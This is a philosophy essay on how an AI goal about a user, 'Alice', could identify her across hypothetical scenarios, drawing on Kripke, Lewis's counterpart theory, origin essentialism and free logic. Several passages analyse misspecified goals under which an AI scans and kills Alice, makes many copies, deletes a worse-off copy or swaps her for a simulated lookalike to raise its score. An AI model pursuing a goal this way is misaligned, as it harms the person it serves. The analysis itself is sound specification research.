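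Kripke agrees that there are limits, and doubts that Nixon could have been an inanimate object. But not being an inanimate object is only a necessary condition for being Nixon, and Kripke sees no reason why there must also be a sufficient condition stated purely in terms of qualities. Koslicki replies that an account with only necessary conditions is incomplete, since more than one candidate may meet them. People who wonder what Alice might have done rarely run into this difficulty, because they stipulate that the scenario includes her.

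### Scenarios that arrive without names

An AI can put her there too. If a language model works out what would follow from "Alice loses her account", her name is in the description from the start. But a machine could also compute a scenario from physical laws and a starting state, and this suggests an argument against the pseudo-problem view:

1. A scenario computed in this way specifies the position and state of every particle at every time. It contains no names.
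2. To score the scenario, a goal about Alice needs to know which pattern of particles, if any, is Alice.
3. So the goal needs a rule that takes a physical description and returns either Alice or nobody.
4. Such a rule is a criterion of identity across scenarios, which Kripke and Plantinga thought we could do without.

Kripke considers a similar question. He grants that if someone describes a possible situation only in terms of molecules, it makes sense to ask whether a particular table would exist in it, and that the answer may be indeterminate. But he adds that we don't have to describe the situation that way, because "this table might have been in another room" is a good description too. That is a fair reply for people, who can choose how to describe what they imagine, but it doesn't help a machine whose only description is in terms of particles.

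A defender of stipulation can give a better answer: the machine can start from the actual world. Suppose an AI knows which particles make up Alice at noon today, and wants to compare sending her a message with staying silent. It computes what follows from the actual state of the world at noon, once with the message added and once without. The AI has already identified Alice in the starting state, so to find her in either outcome it only has to follow her from noon onwards. Any system with a goal about Alice's future must be able to do that anyway. Kripke observes that when we ask what might have happened to something, we ordinarily suppose that history went as it did up to a certain time and then diverged. For ordinary planning, then, the argument fails at step 4, because a rule for following a person through time is enough.

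This answer works less well if the scenario diverges from actual history before Alice exists, or shares no history with it. For example, a machine might compute a universe from slightly different initial conditions and find in it, after billions of years, a woman who looks and talks like Alice. The two histories share no earlier Alice whom we could follow into the scenario. The defender could reply that the computation has only produced a description, that more than one possible world might fit it, and that we may stipulate whether we mean one in which this woman is Alice. But nobody could make that decision separately for each of the enormous number of scenarios an updateless agent might consider. They would have to decide by a rule, and a rule that covers every scenario is a criterion of identity. A goal that applies to every scenario therefore needs such a criterion. This is consistent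 with Kripke's account of how people talk, because ordinary talk doesn't need one.

Developers could choose whatever rule for identifying Alice in other scenarios suits their purposes. But if there is a fact about which person in those scenarios is Alice, a rule that conflicts with it will sometimes make the AI's goal about somebody else.

### The property of being Alice

The simplest account is that someone in another scenario is Alice if they have the property of being Alice. Philosophers call such a property a haecceity, or "thisness". In *Actualism and Thisness* (1981), Adams distinguishes Jimmy Carter's thisness, the property of being identical with Jimmy Carter, from the property of being called "Jimmy Carter". In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* (1979), he had asked whether all facts about the world are purely qualitative or thisness is equally fundamental, and he was inclined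 to accept thisness.

Alice has her haecceity in every scenario where she exists, and nobody else ever has it. But Koslicki raises the worry that philosophers invented haecceities just to answer questions about identity that they could not otherwise answer. Haecceities also don't explain why Nixon couldn't have been a poached egg, since an egg with Nixon's haecceity would be Nixon. A more basic problem for a programmer is that the instruction "find whoever is Alice" doesn't give a procedure for finding her.

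Plantinga describes another kind of property that belongs to the same person in every scenario. Alice is the only user in the actual world. Even in w2, where Bob is the user, Alice has the property of being the user in the actual world, and no one else could have it. The designator user(@) relies on this property. It specifies whom the goal is about, but it doesn't help to find her in w2, because one would have to know which person there was Alice to tell who had the property.

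These are trivial examples of what philosophers call an *individual essence*, a set of properties that a person has wherever she exists and that nobody else has in any scenario. A more informative essence might consist of qualities such as Alice's looks, talents and character. Lenart finds no contemporary defenders of purely qualitative essences, largely because it seems possible for two individuals to be alike in every quality. According to a standard interpretation, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz thought that all of a person's properties were essential. On that view, a woman in another scenario who differed from Alice in any way would not be Alice, so there would be nothing to compare under the Alice goal.

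### Where a person came from

Origin essentialism is more promising. Kripke asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of President Harry Truman and his wife. We might discover that she was, if some fantastic story turned out to be true. But if her parents are who everyone thinks they are, Kripke finds it hard to imagine this very woman growing from a different sperm and egg. The Trumans might have had a daughter who resembled her and even became queen, but that would have been another woman. He admits that the case will leave many people unconvinced.

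He also sketches an argument, which concerns a table, B, that came from a block of wood, A. C is a different block.

1. Someone could have made B from A and, at the same time, made another table, D, from C.
2. In that scenario, B and D are two different tables.
3. Things that are different in one scenario are different in every scenario.
4. So even in a scenario where someone makes D and nobody makes a table from A, D is not B.

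The argument is persuasive when we apply it to people. Alice's parents could presumably have had both Alice and Carol, who would then have been two different people. Carol does not become Alice if Alice is never born, so Carol is not Alice in w3.

But the argument shows only that D could not have been B. To show that *no* table from block C could have been B, Kripke would need to add that any table made from C would have been D. This assumes that a table's origin is enough to determine which table it is, and people who doubt origin essentialism will probably doubt that too.

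Koslicki uses an example by the philosopher Thomas McKay to give a reason to doubt that being originally made of the same matter in the same arrangement is enough to make someone the same person. The matter that made up the newborn Socrates comes together again by chance after his death, in exactly the same arrangement, and makes up the newborn Callias. In another scenario, this matter comes together only once, at a time between the two births, and makes up one man. Socrates could have been born later and Callias earlier, so each has an equal claim to be that man, but they can't both be him. Graeme Forbes, who defends origin essentialism, considered adding a person's place in the order of creation to the conditions for being the same person. But then who someone is would seem to depend on whether somebody else came first.

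So origins are more useful for ruling candidates out than for choosing between them. Even to rule candidates out, a machine needs more than a description of qualities. It has to identify which egg and sperm in the scenario are the ones Alice came from, which raises the original question again, this time about cells. Comparing DNA would not answer it, because identical twins are two people with the same DNA. The machine could trace the atoms in the cells, but then it would have to identify the atoms. Koslicki points out that explanations of this kind either go on forever or end with things whose identity we take for granted.

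### Adam and Noah change places

Chisholm's best-known puzzle asks how much a person can change from one possible world to another. He takes the biblical figures as real, so that Adam lived for 930 years and Noah for 950. In a nearby possible world, Adam lives for 931 years and Noah for 949. It seems reasonable to say that they are still the same two men. In the next world Adam lives for 932 years and Noah for 948, and so on, so that after k steps

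Adam lives for 930 + k years and Noah lives for 950 − k years.

After twenty steps, Adam and Noah have exchanged ages. Chisholm then has them exchange the letters of their names, one at a time, followed by their other properties. In the last world, everything seems the same as in ours, except that Noah eats the forbidden fruit and Adam builds the ark.

The puzzle depends on the transitivity of identity, the principle that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Let a₀ be Adam as he actually is, and let aₖ be the man we reach from him after k steps:

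a₀ = a₁, a₁ = a₂, ..., aₙ₋₁ = aₙ; therefore a₀ = aₙ

Anyone who accepts every small step must accept that Adam could have had Noah's entire life. Chisholm wondered what reason God could have had to create our world instead of the one where Adam and Noah have swapped lives. He also noted that the same steps would exchange any two people.

Suppose Alice has a wellbeing of 8 in w1 and Bob has 5. A chain of changes could lead from w1 to a scenario with all the same qualities, but in which Alice has Bob's life and Bob has Alice's. The Alice goal, which scores a scenario by Alice's wellbeing, gives w1 an 8 and the other scenario a 5. A machine that has only a qualitative description of each scenario cannot give them different scores, because the two descriptions are identical.

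Chisholm saw one way to keep identity across possible worlds and avoid the exchange. We could hold that some of Adam's properties are essential, so that at some step the man is no longer Adam. Chisholm was not happy with this solution. He asked why it should be essential to Adam that he was the first man, or that his name begins with an A. He thought we have no way of finding out which properties are essential to Adam, or whether any are.

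Origin essentialists can reply that Adam has very few essential properties. His age, name and career could all have been different, but his origin could not. Noah had parents and Adam, in the story, had none, so the exchange of properties stops at their origins. Lenart thinks that essentialists who claim fewer essential properties are generally in a better position, partly because there are fewer whose discovery they have to explain.

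Origins can also change in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts Hugh Chandler's example of a bicycle that began with three parts, A + B + C. Suppose any bicycle could have begun with one of its parts different, but not with two. Our bicycle could then have begun as A + B + C′, and a bicycle that began that way could have begun as A + B′ + C′. By transitivity, our bicycle could have begun with two parts different, which contradicts our assumption. A stricter rule, such as requiring 90% of the parts to be the same, only makes the chain longer. The egg that Alice came from could presumably have had one atom different, so her origin raises the same problem.

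Chandler and Nathan Salmon keep identity transitive and restrict which scenarios are possible relative to which. On their view, if our bicycle had begun as A + B + C′, it would have been possible for it to begin as A + B′ + C′, but as things are, it isn't possible. We sometimes talk about possibility this way. For example, Ann could have started her paper earlier, and if she had, it would have been possible for her to finish today, but as things are it isn't. Many philosophers doubt that this applies to what is possible in the most basic sense. It would at least give a goal a boundary, because the goal could exclude any scenario that isn't possible relative to the actual world. An updateless agent could not easily use this boundary, since it chooses its policy as if it did not yet know which scenario was actual.

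Others accept that Adam and Noah could have changed places. On this view, two scenarios can be alike in every quality and differ only in who is who. Philosophers call such identities "bare" because no other facts explain them. One can also argue for bare identities without using small steps. If Adam and Noah have the same essential properties, then Noah could have had any life possible for Adam, including Adam's actual life. Accepting bare identities does not require haecceities, since one can hold that no property of any kind makes Adam who he is.

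Bare identities also don't imply that anyone could have been anything. Lenart argues that a plausible essentialism fits with a moderate view, on which qualities don't always determine who is who, but not with an extreme view, on which any individual could have any qualities. According to the encyclopedia entry, the consensus seems to be that anyone who explains all claims about what is possible for individuals by identity across possible worlds must accept some bare identities. Philosophers who are unwilling to accept them often replace identity with resemblance, which need not be transitive.

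Bare identities cause few problems in ordinary planning, because the AI starts from the actual world and already knows which woman is Alice. If scenarios don't name the people in them, a developer could give the same score to any two that differ only in who is who. The goal would then be about whoever has Alice's qualities and history, rather than strictly about Alice.

### An exact simulation of Alice

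A computer might one day simulate Alice so exactly that the simulated woman thinks, remembers and reacts just as Alice does. Assume that the simulated woman is conscious, though many people would doubt that she could be. An AI could run the simulation to find out how Alice would take a piece of bad news. The woman in the AI's hypothetical scenario is Alice because the AI set out to ask about Alice, and here Kripke's reply works well. But the woman in the computer is part of the actual world. She is hearing bad news now, while Alice is at home and has heard nothing, so they are two people, and no stipulation can make them one. If the news makes the simulated woman miserable, a goal strictly about Alice does not count that misery.

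It is harder to say who the simulated woman is if Alice is no longer at home. Suppose a machine scans Alice's brain, destroying her body in the process, and starts a simulation from the scan. According to the psychological continuity view, a popular view that goes back to John Locke, a person continues to exist as long as someone has memories, intentions and a character that come from hers in the right way. On this view, the simulated woman is Alice. Origin essentialism seems to imply that she isn't, because Alice came from an egg and a sperm and the simulated woman came from a scan and a program. An AI with the Alice goal might have to choose between leaving Alice alone, with a wellbeing of 8, and scanning her so that the simulated woman has a wellbeing of 10. Scanning her serves the goal better if psychological continuity is enough to make the simulated woman Alice, but if she is somebody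 else, the scan kills Alice.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kripke distinguishes between a thing's possible origins and what it could later become. He notes that whether his wooden table could have turned into ice is irrelevant to whether it could have been made of ice originally. Someone who believes in psychological continuity can therefore agree that Alice had to come from a particular egg and sperm, and add that she later moved into a computer. Origin essentialism conflicts with this only if the simulated woman began to exist when the program started. Many origin essentialists may believe that she did, but origin essentialism does not imply it.

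The views also give different answers in cases without computers. If Alice's parents had given her up for adoption at birth, she might have grown up in another country with a different name, a different language and little of her present character. This woman is Alice by origin. But she has none of the memories or intentions of the woman who signed up for the assistant, so a rule that identified Alice in each scenario by her psychology would miss her. The same rule would count a woman in some computed universe as Alice if she had all of Alice's memories by coincidence. Even believers in psychological continuity would usually deny that this second woman is Alice, because her memories do not come from Alice.

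It seems sensible for a specification to use Alice's origin to find the beginning of her life in a scenario, and then some form of continuity to follow her from there. This would count the adopted girl as Alice and exclude the woman whose memories match hers only by coincidence. The designers would still have to decide whether a person can continue through a scan. They would also have to decide what the goal should do if more than one woman continues from the same Alice, either because the scan leaves her body unharmed or because two computers run it.

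## Can resemblance do the work of identity?

Two women who both continue from Alice can't both be identical to her. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to describe other scenarios without requiring anyone in them to be identical to Alice. In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968), he places each individual in only one possible world, so Alice exists only in the actual world. Other worlds contain her *counterparts*, people who resemble her closely in important respects, and more closely than anyone else in their worlds does. "Alice might have been a doctor" is true if at least one of her counterparts is a doctor.

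### Worlds with no inhabitants in common

The theory uses ordinary logic and four basic predicates. Ww means that w is a world, Ixw that x is in w, Ax that x is actual, and Cxy that x is a counterpart of y. Of Lewis's eight postulates, these matter most for a goal about Alice:

- Nothing is in two worlds.
- Anything in a world is a counterpart of itself.
- Nothing is a counterpart of anything else in its own world.

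The other postulates are mostly housekeeping, such as that one world contains all and only the actual things. With *a* for Alice, a claim about what is possible for her and a claim about what is necessary for her become:

Alice might have been a doctor: ∃w ∃x (Ww ∧ Ixw ∧ Cxa ∧ x is a doctor)

Alice is necessarily human: ∀w ∀x ((Ww ∧ Ixw ∧ Cxa) → x is human)

The first formula means that some world contains a counterpart of Alice who is a doctor, and the second that every counterpart of Alice, in any world, is human. Neither contains a "necessarily" or "possibly" that a variable could occur inside, so Quine's objection to quantifying in does not apply. Lewis accepts the essentialism that Quine disliked. On his account, Alice's essential attributes are the ones she shares with all her counterparts.

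Resemblance works differently from identity. A woman in one world may closely resemble Alice, and a woman in a second world may closely resemble the first, but the second woman may not be enough like Alice to be her counterpart. This blocks Chisholm's puzzle, because the fact that Adam can survive each small change does not imply that he could have had Noah's whole life. Lewis also imagines a person in another world who is a blend of you and your brother, but more like your brother. If nobody else there is as much like you, that person is your counterpart. But you are not theirs, because your brother resembles them more than you do. If a world contains twins who resemble you equally, and more closely than anyone else there, both are your counterparts. If nobody in a world is much like you, you have no counterpart there.

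Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Sider (2006), in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, points out that counterpart theorists needn't believe this, since they can treat worlds as something like stories. That version suits an AI, whose scenarios are descriptions or computations. But the resemblance then has to hold between the people described, not just between the descriptions, since two customer records might look alike because both are mostly blank. Sider suggests, roughly, that two descriptions represent counterparts if someone who fitted the first would be relevantly similar to someone who fitted the second.

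### Which resemblances count

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, admits that the counterpart relation is "not very settled at all". It is unclear which respects of similarity count and how much, how similar a counterpart must be, and whether a better candidate rules out a good one. In conversation, context usually settles these questions, and Lewis thinks people adjust so readily that it is hard to say anything false about essences. An extreme context could make everything a counterpart of everything else, or each thing a counterpart of itself alone.

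A common way to pick out a person's counterparts is to give decisive weight to origins. Lewis thinks we need to do this to make sense of the possibility that Hitler led a blameless life while someone else led a life just like Hitler's actual one. The choice also matters in scenario w3, where Alice was never born and Carol, her parents' daughter, has a wellbeing of 10. Carol is not Alice's counterpart if origins are decisive, but she may be if family and circumstances count for most, in which case a goal that follows counterparts would give w3 a score of 10.

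One thing can also have different counterparts under different names. Sider discusses Allan Gibbard's example of a lump of clay, Lumpl, that someone creates already in the shape of a statue, Goliath, and later vaporizes. The lump and the statue exist for exactly the same time and seem to be one thing, yet we want to say that Lumpl could have survived being squashed and Goliath could not. Counterpart theorists can accept that they are one thing and that both of these claims are true, because its counterparts under the name "Lumpl" resemble it as a lump, while those under "Goliath" resemble it as a statue. The same reasoning would let a developer hold that Alice *is* her body and still include in the goal scenarios in which she exists without it, which would be inconsistent on Kripke's account.

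The designers of a utility function have to specify the counterpart relation explicitly, because there is no conversational context to settle it. Requiring a counterpart to resemble Alice more than anyone else does is risky. Suppose an illness changes Alice's personality and leaves her with a wellbeing of 3. An AI could then create a simulated woman who is more like the old Alice than Alice now is, with a wellbeing of 9. If only the closest match counts, the goal's score rises from 3 to 9 even though Alice is no better off. Giving decisive weight to biological origins would prevent this, but it would also exclude a scan of Alice that some people would regard as Alice herself.

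### Why should Humphrey care?

Hubert Humphrey lost the 1968 presidential election to Nixon, and presumably cared that he might have won. Kripke objects that on Lewis's theory this possibility is about a different man, and that Humphrey "could not care less" whether another man won in another world, however closely that man resembled him.

Lewis replies that Humphrey himself has the property of being someone who might have won, because what he is like makes some winners his counterparts. Lewis also considers saying that Humphrey is a huge object with parts in many worlds, and that some of those parts win. He sees no advantage in this, because Humphrey and Nixon together already make up an object with a part that won, and that doesn't show that Humphrey might have won. The winner has to be a *counterpart* of the man who lost, and the theory includes that without the huge object.

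Sider adds that people can care about a property under one description and not under another. Humphrey may care about possibly winning and be indifferent to having a counterpart who wins, even if these are the same property. Merricks, a critic of counterpart theory, suggests in *The End of Counterpart Theory* (2003) that its defenders compare Humphrey to a parched man who wants water but says he couldn't care less about H2O.

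This reply covers only people who don't know the analysis. De, in *On the Humphrey Objection to Modal Realism*, argues that anyone who accepts that possibly winning and having a winning counterpart are the same property can't reasonably care about one and not the other. We also can't ignore such attitudes altogether. If someone analysed happiness in terms of dancing fairies, we could fairly object that fairies seem to have nothing to do with happiness. But De also observes that someone can care about having a winning counterpart without caring for the counterpart, just as a pianist can want to play like John without caring much about John. In the end De gives little weight to what people care about. He thinks it more important that an account of what is possible for Humphrey should not depend on anybody else.

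In *Alethic modalities, temporal modalities, and representation*, Benovsky makes the dependence on somebody else seem less strange. He imagines that a double, Jerry, who is exactly as fit and as good a climber as he is, climbs Everest. Benovsky is pleased for Jerry, and then for himself, because Jerry's success means that Benovsky could climb it too. He argues that a counterpart in another world represents a possibility for us in the same way.

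### From truth conditions to goals

These replies defend an account of what makes "Humphrey might have won" true. People can say true things without knowing what makes them true, so Humphrey's indifference doesn't refute the account. But developers choose an AI's goal, and they can reject a goal because it isn't what they want. If Alice learns that her assistant scores scenarios by the wellbeing of women who resemble her, she may object that she wanted it to look after *her*, and her objection need not rest on a misunderstanding of possibility. The Humphrey objection therefore has more force against a goal than against a truth condition, at least in principle.

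It causes few problems in ordinary planning, though. Suppose an AI compares sending Alice a message with staying silent. On Lewis's theory, the woman who reads the message in a merely possible outcome is only a counterpart of Alice. But if the AI sends the message, Alice herself will read it, so the counterpart's wellbeing matters as a forecast of Alice's, much as Jerry's climb mattered to Benovsky. De points out that whether someone has a counterpart of a certain kind is normally a matter of necessity, so nobody can change it. Nor can an AI improve life for people in other possible worlds. Its actions affect only the actual world, where the person it helps is Alice.

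The objection is much more serious when the lookalike is real. The simulated woman with a wellbeing of 9 would live in the same world as Alice, who still has a wellbeing of 3. Alice could reasonably say that the other woman's good fortune doesn't matter to her. Lewis's original theory gives the right result because it allows Alice no counterpart in her own world except herself, but he later dropped that restriction for some contexts.

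Keeping the postulate would, oddly, make a goal value the same events differently depending on whether they had actually happened. For example, a scenario might contain two women who resemble Alice equally well, one with a wellbeing of 7 and the other with a wellbeing of 2. If the scenario is hypothetical, both women are her counterparts, so both of their wellbeings count. If the scenario is actual and Alice is the woman with a wellbeing of 2, only the 2 counts.

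A similar problem arises across time. Sider defends the view that ordinary names refer to momentary stages of people, and that "Alice will be happy" is true if a later counterpart of today's stage is happy. Benovsky doubts that being represented by a counterpart is enough, because somebody else climbing Everest yesterday doesn't mean that Benovsky did. *Counterpart Theories* (2021) argues that counterparts at other times can survive this objection just as well as counterparts in other worlds can. Almost everything an assistant does for Alice benefits her later, so it matters how the goal picks out the later Alice. Resemblance alone would be a bad criterion, because a lookalike could take her place. If the goal also requires the later woman's memories or body to come from Alice's in the right way, a developer can leave the philosophical dispute open.

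### What happens to the logic

Resemblance is a looser relation than identity, so some familiar logical principles fail. Some fail because a counterpart of a person's counterpart may not be that person's counterpart, and others because a person can have several counterparts in one world, or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterpart-theoretic Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic* describes these failures and the available repairs.

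Without transitivity, "it is possible that Alice might have been a chess champion" doesn't imply that she might have been one. She may have a counterpart who has a chess-playing counterpart, but no chess-playing counterpart of her own. This isn't a problem if a system pursuing a goal compares every scenario directly with the actual Alice. But a system that imagines a slightly different Alice, takes her as its new standard, and repeats the process might end up with a woman who is nothing like Alice.

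If a person can have several counterparts in one world, identity becomes contingent. Suppose "Alice" and "Ms Reed" name the same woman. World w4 contains two copies of her, so one can stand in for Alice and the other for Ms Reed. "Alice is Alice" is then necessary, but "Alice is Ms Reed" is not. Kripke found a related result bizarre. On Lewis's translation, it can be true that everyone, Alice included, might have been distinct from Alice, yet false that Alice might have been distinct from herself. Lewis answers that "possibly" contains hidden quantifiers that bind the variables after it, so replacing one variable with another there is an error, as it would be in ordinary logic.

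That is a fair defence of the logic, but a goal could still have the same problem. Alice is Ms Reed, so Alice's wellbeing minus Ms Reed's wellbeing should be zero in every scenario. In w4 it could be 7 − 2 = 5, so an AI that has records under both names might conclude that Alice's interests conflict with Ms Reed's. The designers can prevent this by defining the goal so that all her names refer to the same counterpart within each scenario.

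Goals about two people need similar care. Lewis imagines twin brothers, Dee and Dum, and a world with two duplicate planets, each with its own pair of twins. A counterpart of Dee on one planet is unrelated to a counterpart of Dum on the other, so the translation makes it true that Dee and Dum might have been unrelated, which seems wrong. Lewis recommends asking what is possible for the *pair*, since a pair of strangers is a poor counterpart of a pair of twins. An AI whose goal is that Alice live near her daughter should look for a counterpart of the mother and daughter together. Otherwise, it might match Alice with a woman on one planet and her daughter with a girl on the other.

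On Lewis's translation, a guarantee about named people covers only the worlds where all of them have counterparts. "Necessarily, Alice and Bob are both safe" can therefore be true while "necessarily, Alice is safe" is false, because Alice may be unsafe in a world where Bob has no counterpart. A safety rule written in the first form would not protect her there. For the same reason, a rule that Alice must necessarily exist would be satisfied even if some scenarios didn't contain her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the trouble comes from this reading of "necessarily" and would also arise if we followed people across worlds by identity. A utility function that scores scenarios one at a time doesn't use "necessarily", so it avoids this problem, but it still needs a rule for scenarios without Alice.

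The word "actually" also causes trouble, because it leads from a hypothetical person back to a real one. Sider supposes that one person could have been exactly as a second person in fact is. The first person's counterpart will then resemble the second person more than the first. This matters for Christiano's proposal that an AI follow a person's judgment after idealized reflection. Suppose reflection would make Alice exactly like the actual Bob. An AI that used resemblance to work out whose actual life her judgments concerned would choose Bob's. It could avoid this mistake by keeping track of whom the reflection started from. Sider revises the translation in a similar way, but reports the philosopher Timothy Williamson's objection that the revision still gives the wrong result for an intuitively equivalent sentence, which introduces the person again inside the hypothetical. Sider says he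 isn't sure how to respond.

### "If I were you"

Having two counterparts in one scenario can also be useful. Someone who regrets a crime might say, "If I were a police officer, I would arrest me." Deigan observes in *Counterfactual Double Lives* that this sentence describes one person arresting another. If "I" and "me" both rigidly refer to the speaker, the officer must be arresting himself, which isn't what the speaker means.

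Deigan's solution builds on Lewis's 1973 explanation of "If I were you". To understand the phrase, we imagine someone with my ideas in your predicament. That person is your counterpart with respect to predicament and mine with respect to ideas. Similarly, the officer and the offender can both be counterparts of the speaker, but in different respects.

Defenders of identity could reply that nobody can be somebody else, so "If I were you" describes something impossible, and impossible suppositions prove little. That reply doesn't cover "I would arrest me", because the speaker could have been a police officer. Defenders could also say that one of the pronouns stands for a description, as when a condemned prisoner says, "I am traditionally allowed to order whatever I like for my last meal." Deigan tests this by adding a name. "He, Pope Francis, is usually an Italian" no longer has a sensible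 reading about popes in general, whereas "I would arrest me, Mike Deigan" still describes two people. He concedes that his account is so flexible that it may predict readings nobody would hear.

If Alice asks an assistant what it would do in her place, she presumably wants it to imagine someone in her situation with the assistant's ideas. But "ideas" covers both knowledge and aims. Good advice would usually use the assistant's knowledge and keep Alice's aims, so a specification would have to treat similarity in knowledge separately from similarity in aims.

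### Two copies of Alice

If both copies in w4 are Alice's counterparts, the goal could take the best score, the worst, the sum or the average. The first two rules correspond to Lewis's translations. The best score is like a claim about what is possible for Alice, because some counterpart in w4 has a wellbeing of at least 7. The worst score is like a claim about what is necessary for her, because every counterpart there has a wellbeing of at least 2. The table shows how each rule responds to changes in w4.

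| Scenario | Best | Worst | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w4 as it stands | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| The AI raises the worse-off copy from 2 to 6 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 6.5 |
| The AI deletes the worse-off copy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The AI adds a copy at 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| The AI adds a copy at 9 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 6 |

Using the sum rewards making copies. Five copies with a wellbeing of 2 each would score 10, which beats w1, where Alice has a wellbeing of 8. This is partly because zero is the worst possible life, so even a wretched copy adds something. If we moved the zero point by subtracting 5 from everyone's score, w1 would be worth 3 and w4 would be worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the sum would now rank w1 higher. Subtracting the same amount from everyone never changes the ranking by best, worst or average score, but it changes a sum more when there are more people. Even with the new zero point, four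 copies who each had a wellbeing of 6 on the old scale would beat w1 by 4 to 3, though each would be worse off than Alice is in w1.

If only the best score among the copies counts, the AI has no reason to help anyone except the copy who is doing best. It also has a reason to make many copies and gamble. If each new copy had an independent 10% chance of a wellbeing of 10, making 22 of them would give the AI a better than 90% chance of a perfect score, whatever happened to the rest.

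Using the worst-off copy's score never rewards adding a copy, and it directs help to whoever needs it most. But it also rewards deleting that copy. In the table, deleting the worse-off copy scores 7, while raising her wellbeing to 6 scores only 6. The average has the same fault, since deleting her scores 7 and helping her scores 6.5. Scoring whole lives, including those of copies that no longer run, would stop the AI from removing a bad score by deleting the person.

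Sider offers a way to avoid combining scores. He treats a world with several counterparts of one person as several possibilities for that person, each with only one of them as the counterpart. His example is a world whose history repeats forever, with a duplicate of him bouncing a basketball in every age. In one possibility he is the first of the basketball bouncers, in another he is the second, and so on. On this approach, w4 contains a possibility in which Alice has a wellbeing of 7 and another in which she has 2, but none in which she has 9. This is a good reason not to use the sum in a goal about one person.

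Sider's approach doesn't determine how likely each possibility is. If they are equally likely, the expected score is 4.5, which gives some support to using the average. But the average can reward an AI for neglecting Alice. If Alice has a wellbeing of 2 and the AI makes nine copies with a wellbeing of 10, the average is 9.2. To prevent this, the goal would have to follow the original Alice for as long as she exists and not count copies made alongside her. The copies would still matter if they were conscious, but the AI could look after them out of a general concern for people, without treating their happiness as a substitute for hers.

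## What should a goal say about scenarios in which the person does not exist?

Even a goal that follows the original Alice for as long as she exists assigns no score to w3, the scenario in which her parents had Carol and Alice never existed. A developer could pick a number, but it helps to know first whether anything is true of Alice in w3, which depends on which individuals a scenario contains.

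### Fixed and varying domains

Logicians call the individuals in a scenario its domain. In Marcus's model, every scenario has the same domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* explains two consequences of a fixed domain. Here ◊ means "possibly", and φ stands for any condition on x.

Barcan formula: ◊∃x φ → ∃x ◊φ

Converse Barcan formula: ∃x ◊φ → ◊∃x φ

Both hold because "possibly" means "in some scenario". If all scenarios share one domain, it makes no difference whether we choose the scenario first or the individual first.

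The Barcan formula, named after Marcus (born Ruth Barcan), says that if there could have been something of a certain kind, then there is something that could have been of that kind. This is often harmless. Nobody has climbed the Dawn Wall in Yosemite alone and without ropes, but somebody could, and the people who could are living climbers. The encyclopedia contrasts this with Pope Francis, who had no children but might have had some. If nobody could have had different parents, then no actual person could have been his child, yet the formula still implies that there is something that could have been his child. Likewise, if w1 is the actual world and Alice's parents never had Carol, the formula implies that w1 contains something that could have been Carol.

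The converse formula causes trouble for Alice herself:

1. Alice might not have existed, so there is an x such that, possibly, nothing is identical to x.
2. By the converse formula, there could have been an x such that nothing is identical to x.
3. But any such x would be identical to itself, so the second line describes an impossibility.

With a fixed domain, then, Alice could not have failed to exist, and neither could anything else.

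Kripke avoided both results in 1963 by giving each scenario its own domain, so that "there is" covers only the individuals who exist in the scenario under discussion. Moving from w1 to w3 adds Carol to the domain, which is a counterexample to the Barcan formula, and removes Alice, which is a counterexample to its converse.

Ordinary logic lets us infer from "everything is φ" that Alice is φ. With varying domains, this inference is no longer safe, because Alice may be missing from the domain. Kripke kept the usual rules by stating his axioms without names, but someone writing a goal about Alice needs a name for her. A more common repair adds a condition: if everything is φ, and Alice exists, then Alice is φ.

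### Would Alice still be something?

Actualists hold that only actual things exist. On this view, nothing in w3 is Alice, but we can still describe w3 as a scenario without her because she exists in the actual world. Timothy Williamson instead accepts the consequence of the fixed domain. His view, necessitism, is that everything exists necessarily. In w3, Alice would still be something, but only what the encyclopedia calls "a featureless point in logical space", with no body, no consciousness and no place in space or time.

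Most philosophers find this hard to believe. But necessitists can keep the simplest logic, and they can explain why Pope Francis might have had a child by saying that there is something that could have been his child. Williamson also challenges actualists to explain what being actual adds to merely being. Some object that logic shouldn't settle such questions. Williamson replies in *Stalnaker on the interaction of modality with quantification and identity* that people have contested almost every principle of logic on metaphysical grounds, so a logic limited to uncontested principles would have hardly any.

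I don't think a developer has to take sides, since necessitism doesn't supply the missing score.

A necessitist can ask about Alice's wellbeing in w3, but she isn't conscious there, so she has no wellbeing, just as a number has none. Necessitists and their opponents therefore both need a rule for w3. Necessitism also makes general goals harder to write. The goal "everything that could be a person flourishes" would cover countless merely possible people, none of whom flourishes, so a necessitist developer would have to restrict it to concrete people.

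### Names that refer to nothing

The definition of a rigid designator leaves open whether "Alice" refers to anyone with respect to w3, where Alice doesn't exist. *In Defence of Obstinacy* uses Nathan Salmon's distinction between obstinately and persistently rigid designators. An *obstinately* rigid designator refers to the same individual with respect to every scenario, including those where that individual doesn't exist. A *persistently* rigid one refers to nothing with respect to those scenarios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke in places suggests the persistent kind. The obstinate kind seems more natural for a goal, because the AI uses the name in the actual world, where Alice exists, to talk about w3. In a program, an obstinate name would still return Alice, and the program would fail when it looked up her wellbeing in w3, whereas a persistent name would already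 fail to return anyone.

Free logic, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010), gives rules for names that may be empty. Classical logic assumes that every name refers to something, so from "Sleipnir does not exist", a truth about the god Odin's horse, one could infer that there exists something that does not exist. Free logic blocks the inference by letting us generalise only from names of things that exist. Its three main versions differ over simple sentences such as "Alice suffers" when "Alice" is empty:

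- In negative free logic, all such sentences are false. Aristotle took this view of "Socrates is well" and "Socrates is sick" if there is no Socrates.
- In positive free logic, some are true, at least those like "Alice is Alice".
- In neutral free logic, they are neither true nor false.

The choice affects what an AI tries to do. In negative free logic, "Alice flourishes" is false in w3, where Alice does not exist, so a system told to make it true would count w3 as a failure. "Alice suffers" is also false there, which makes "Alice does not suffer" true. A system told only to prevent her suffering would therefore count w3 as a complete success, even though the two instructions sound like parts of the same concern.

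Negative free logic also has a theorem that if neither of two names refers to anything, replacing one with the other never changes whether a sentence is true. No fact in w3 would then distinguish Alice from anyone else who doesn't exist there, so a developer who wanted Alice's absence to count for more than a stranger's would have to write that into the goal.

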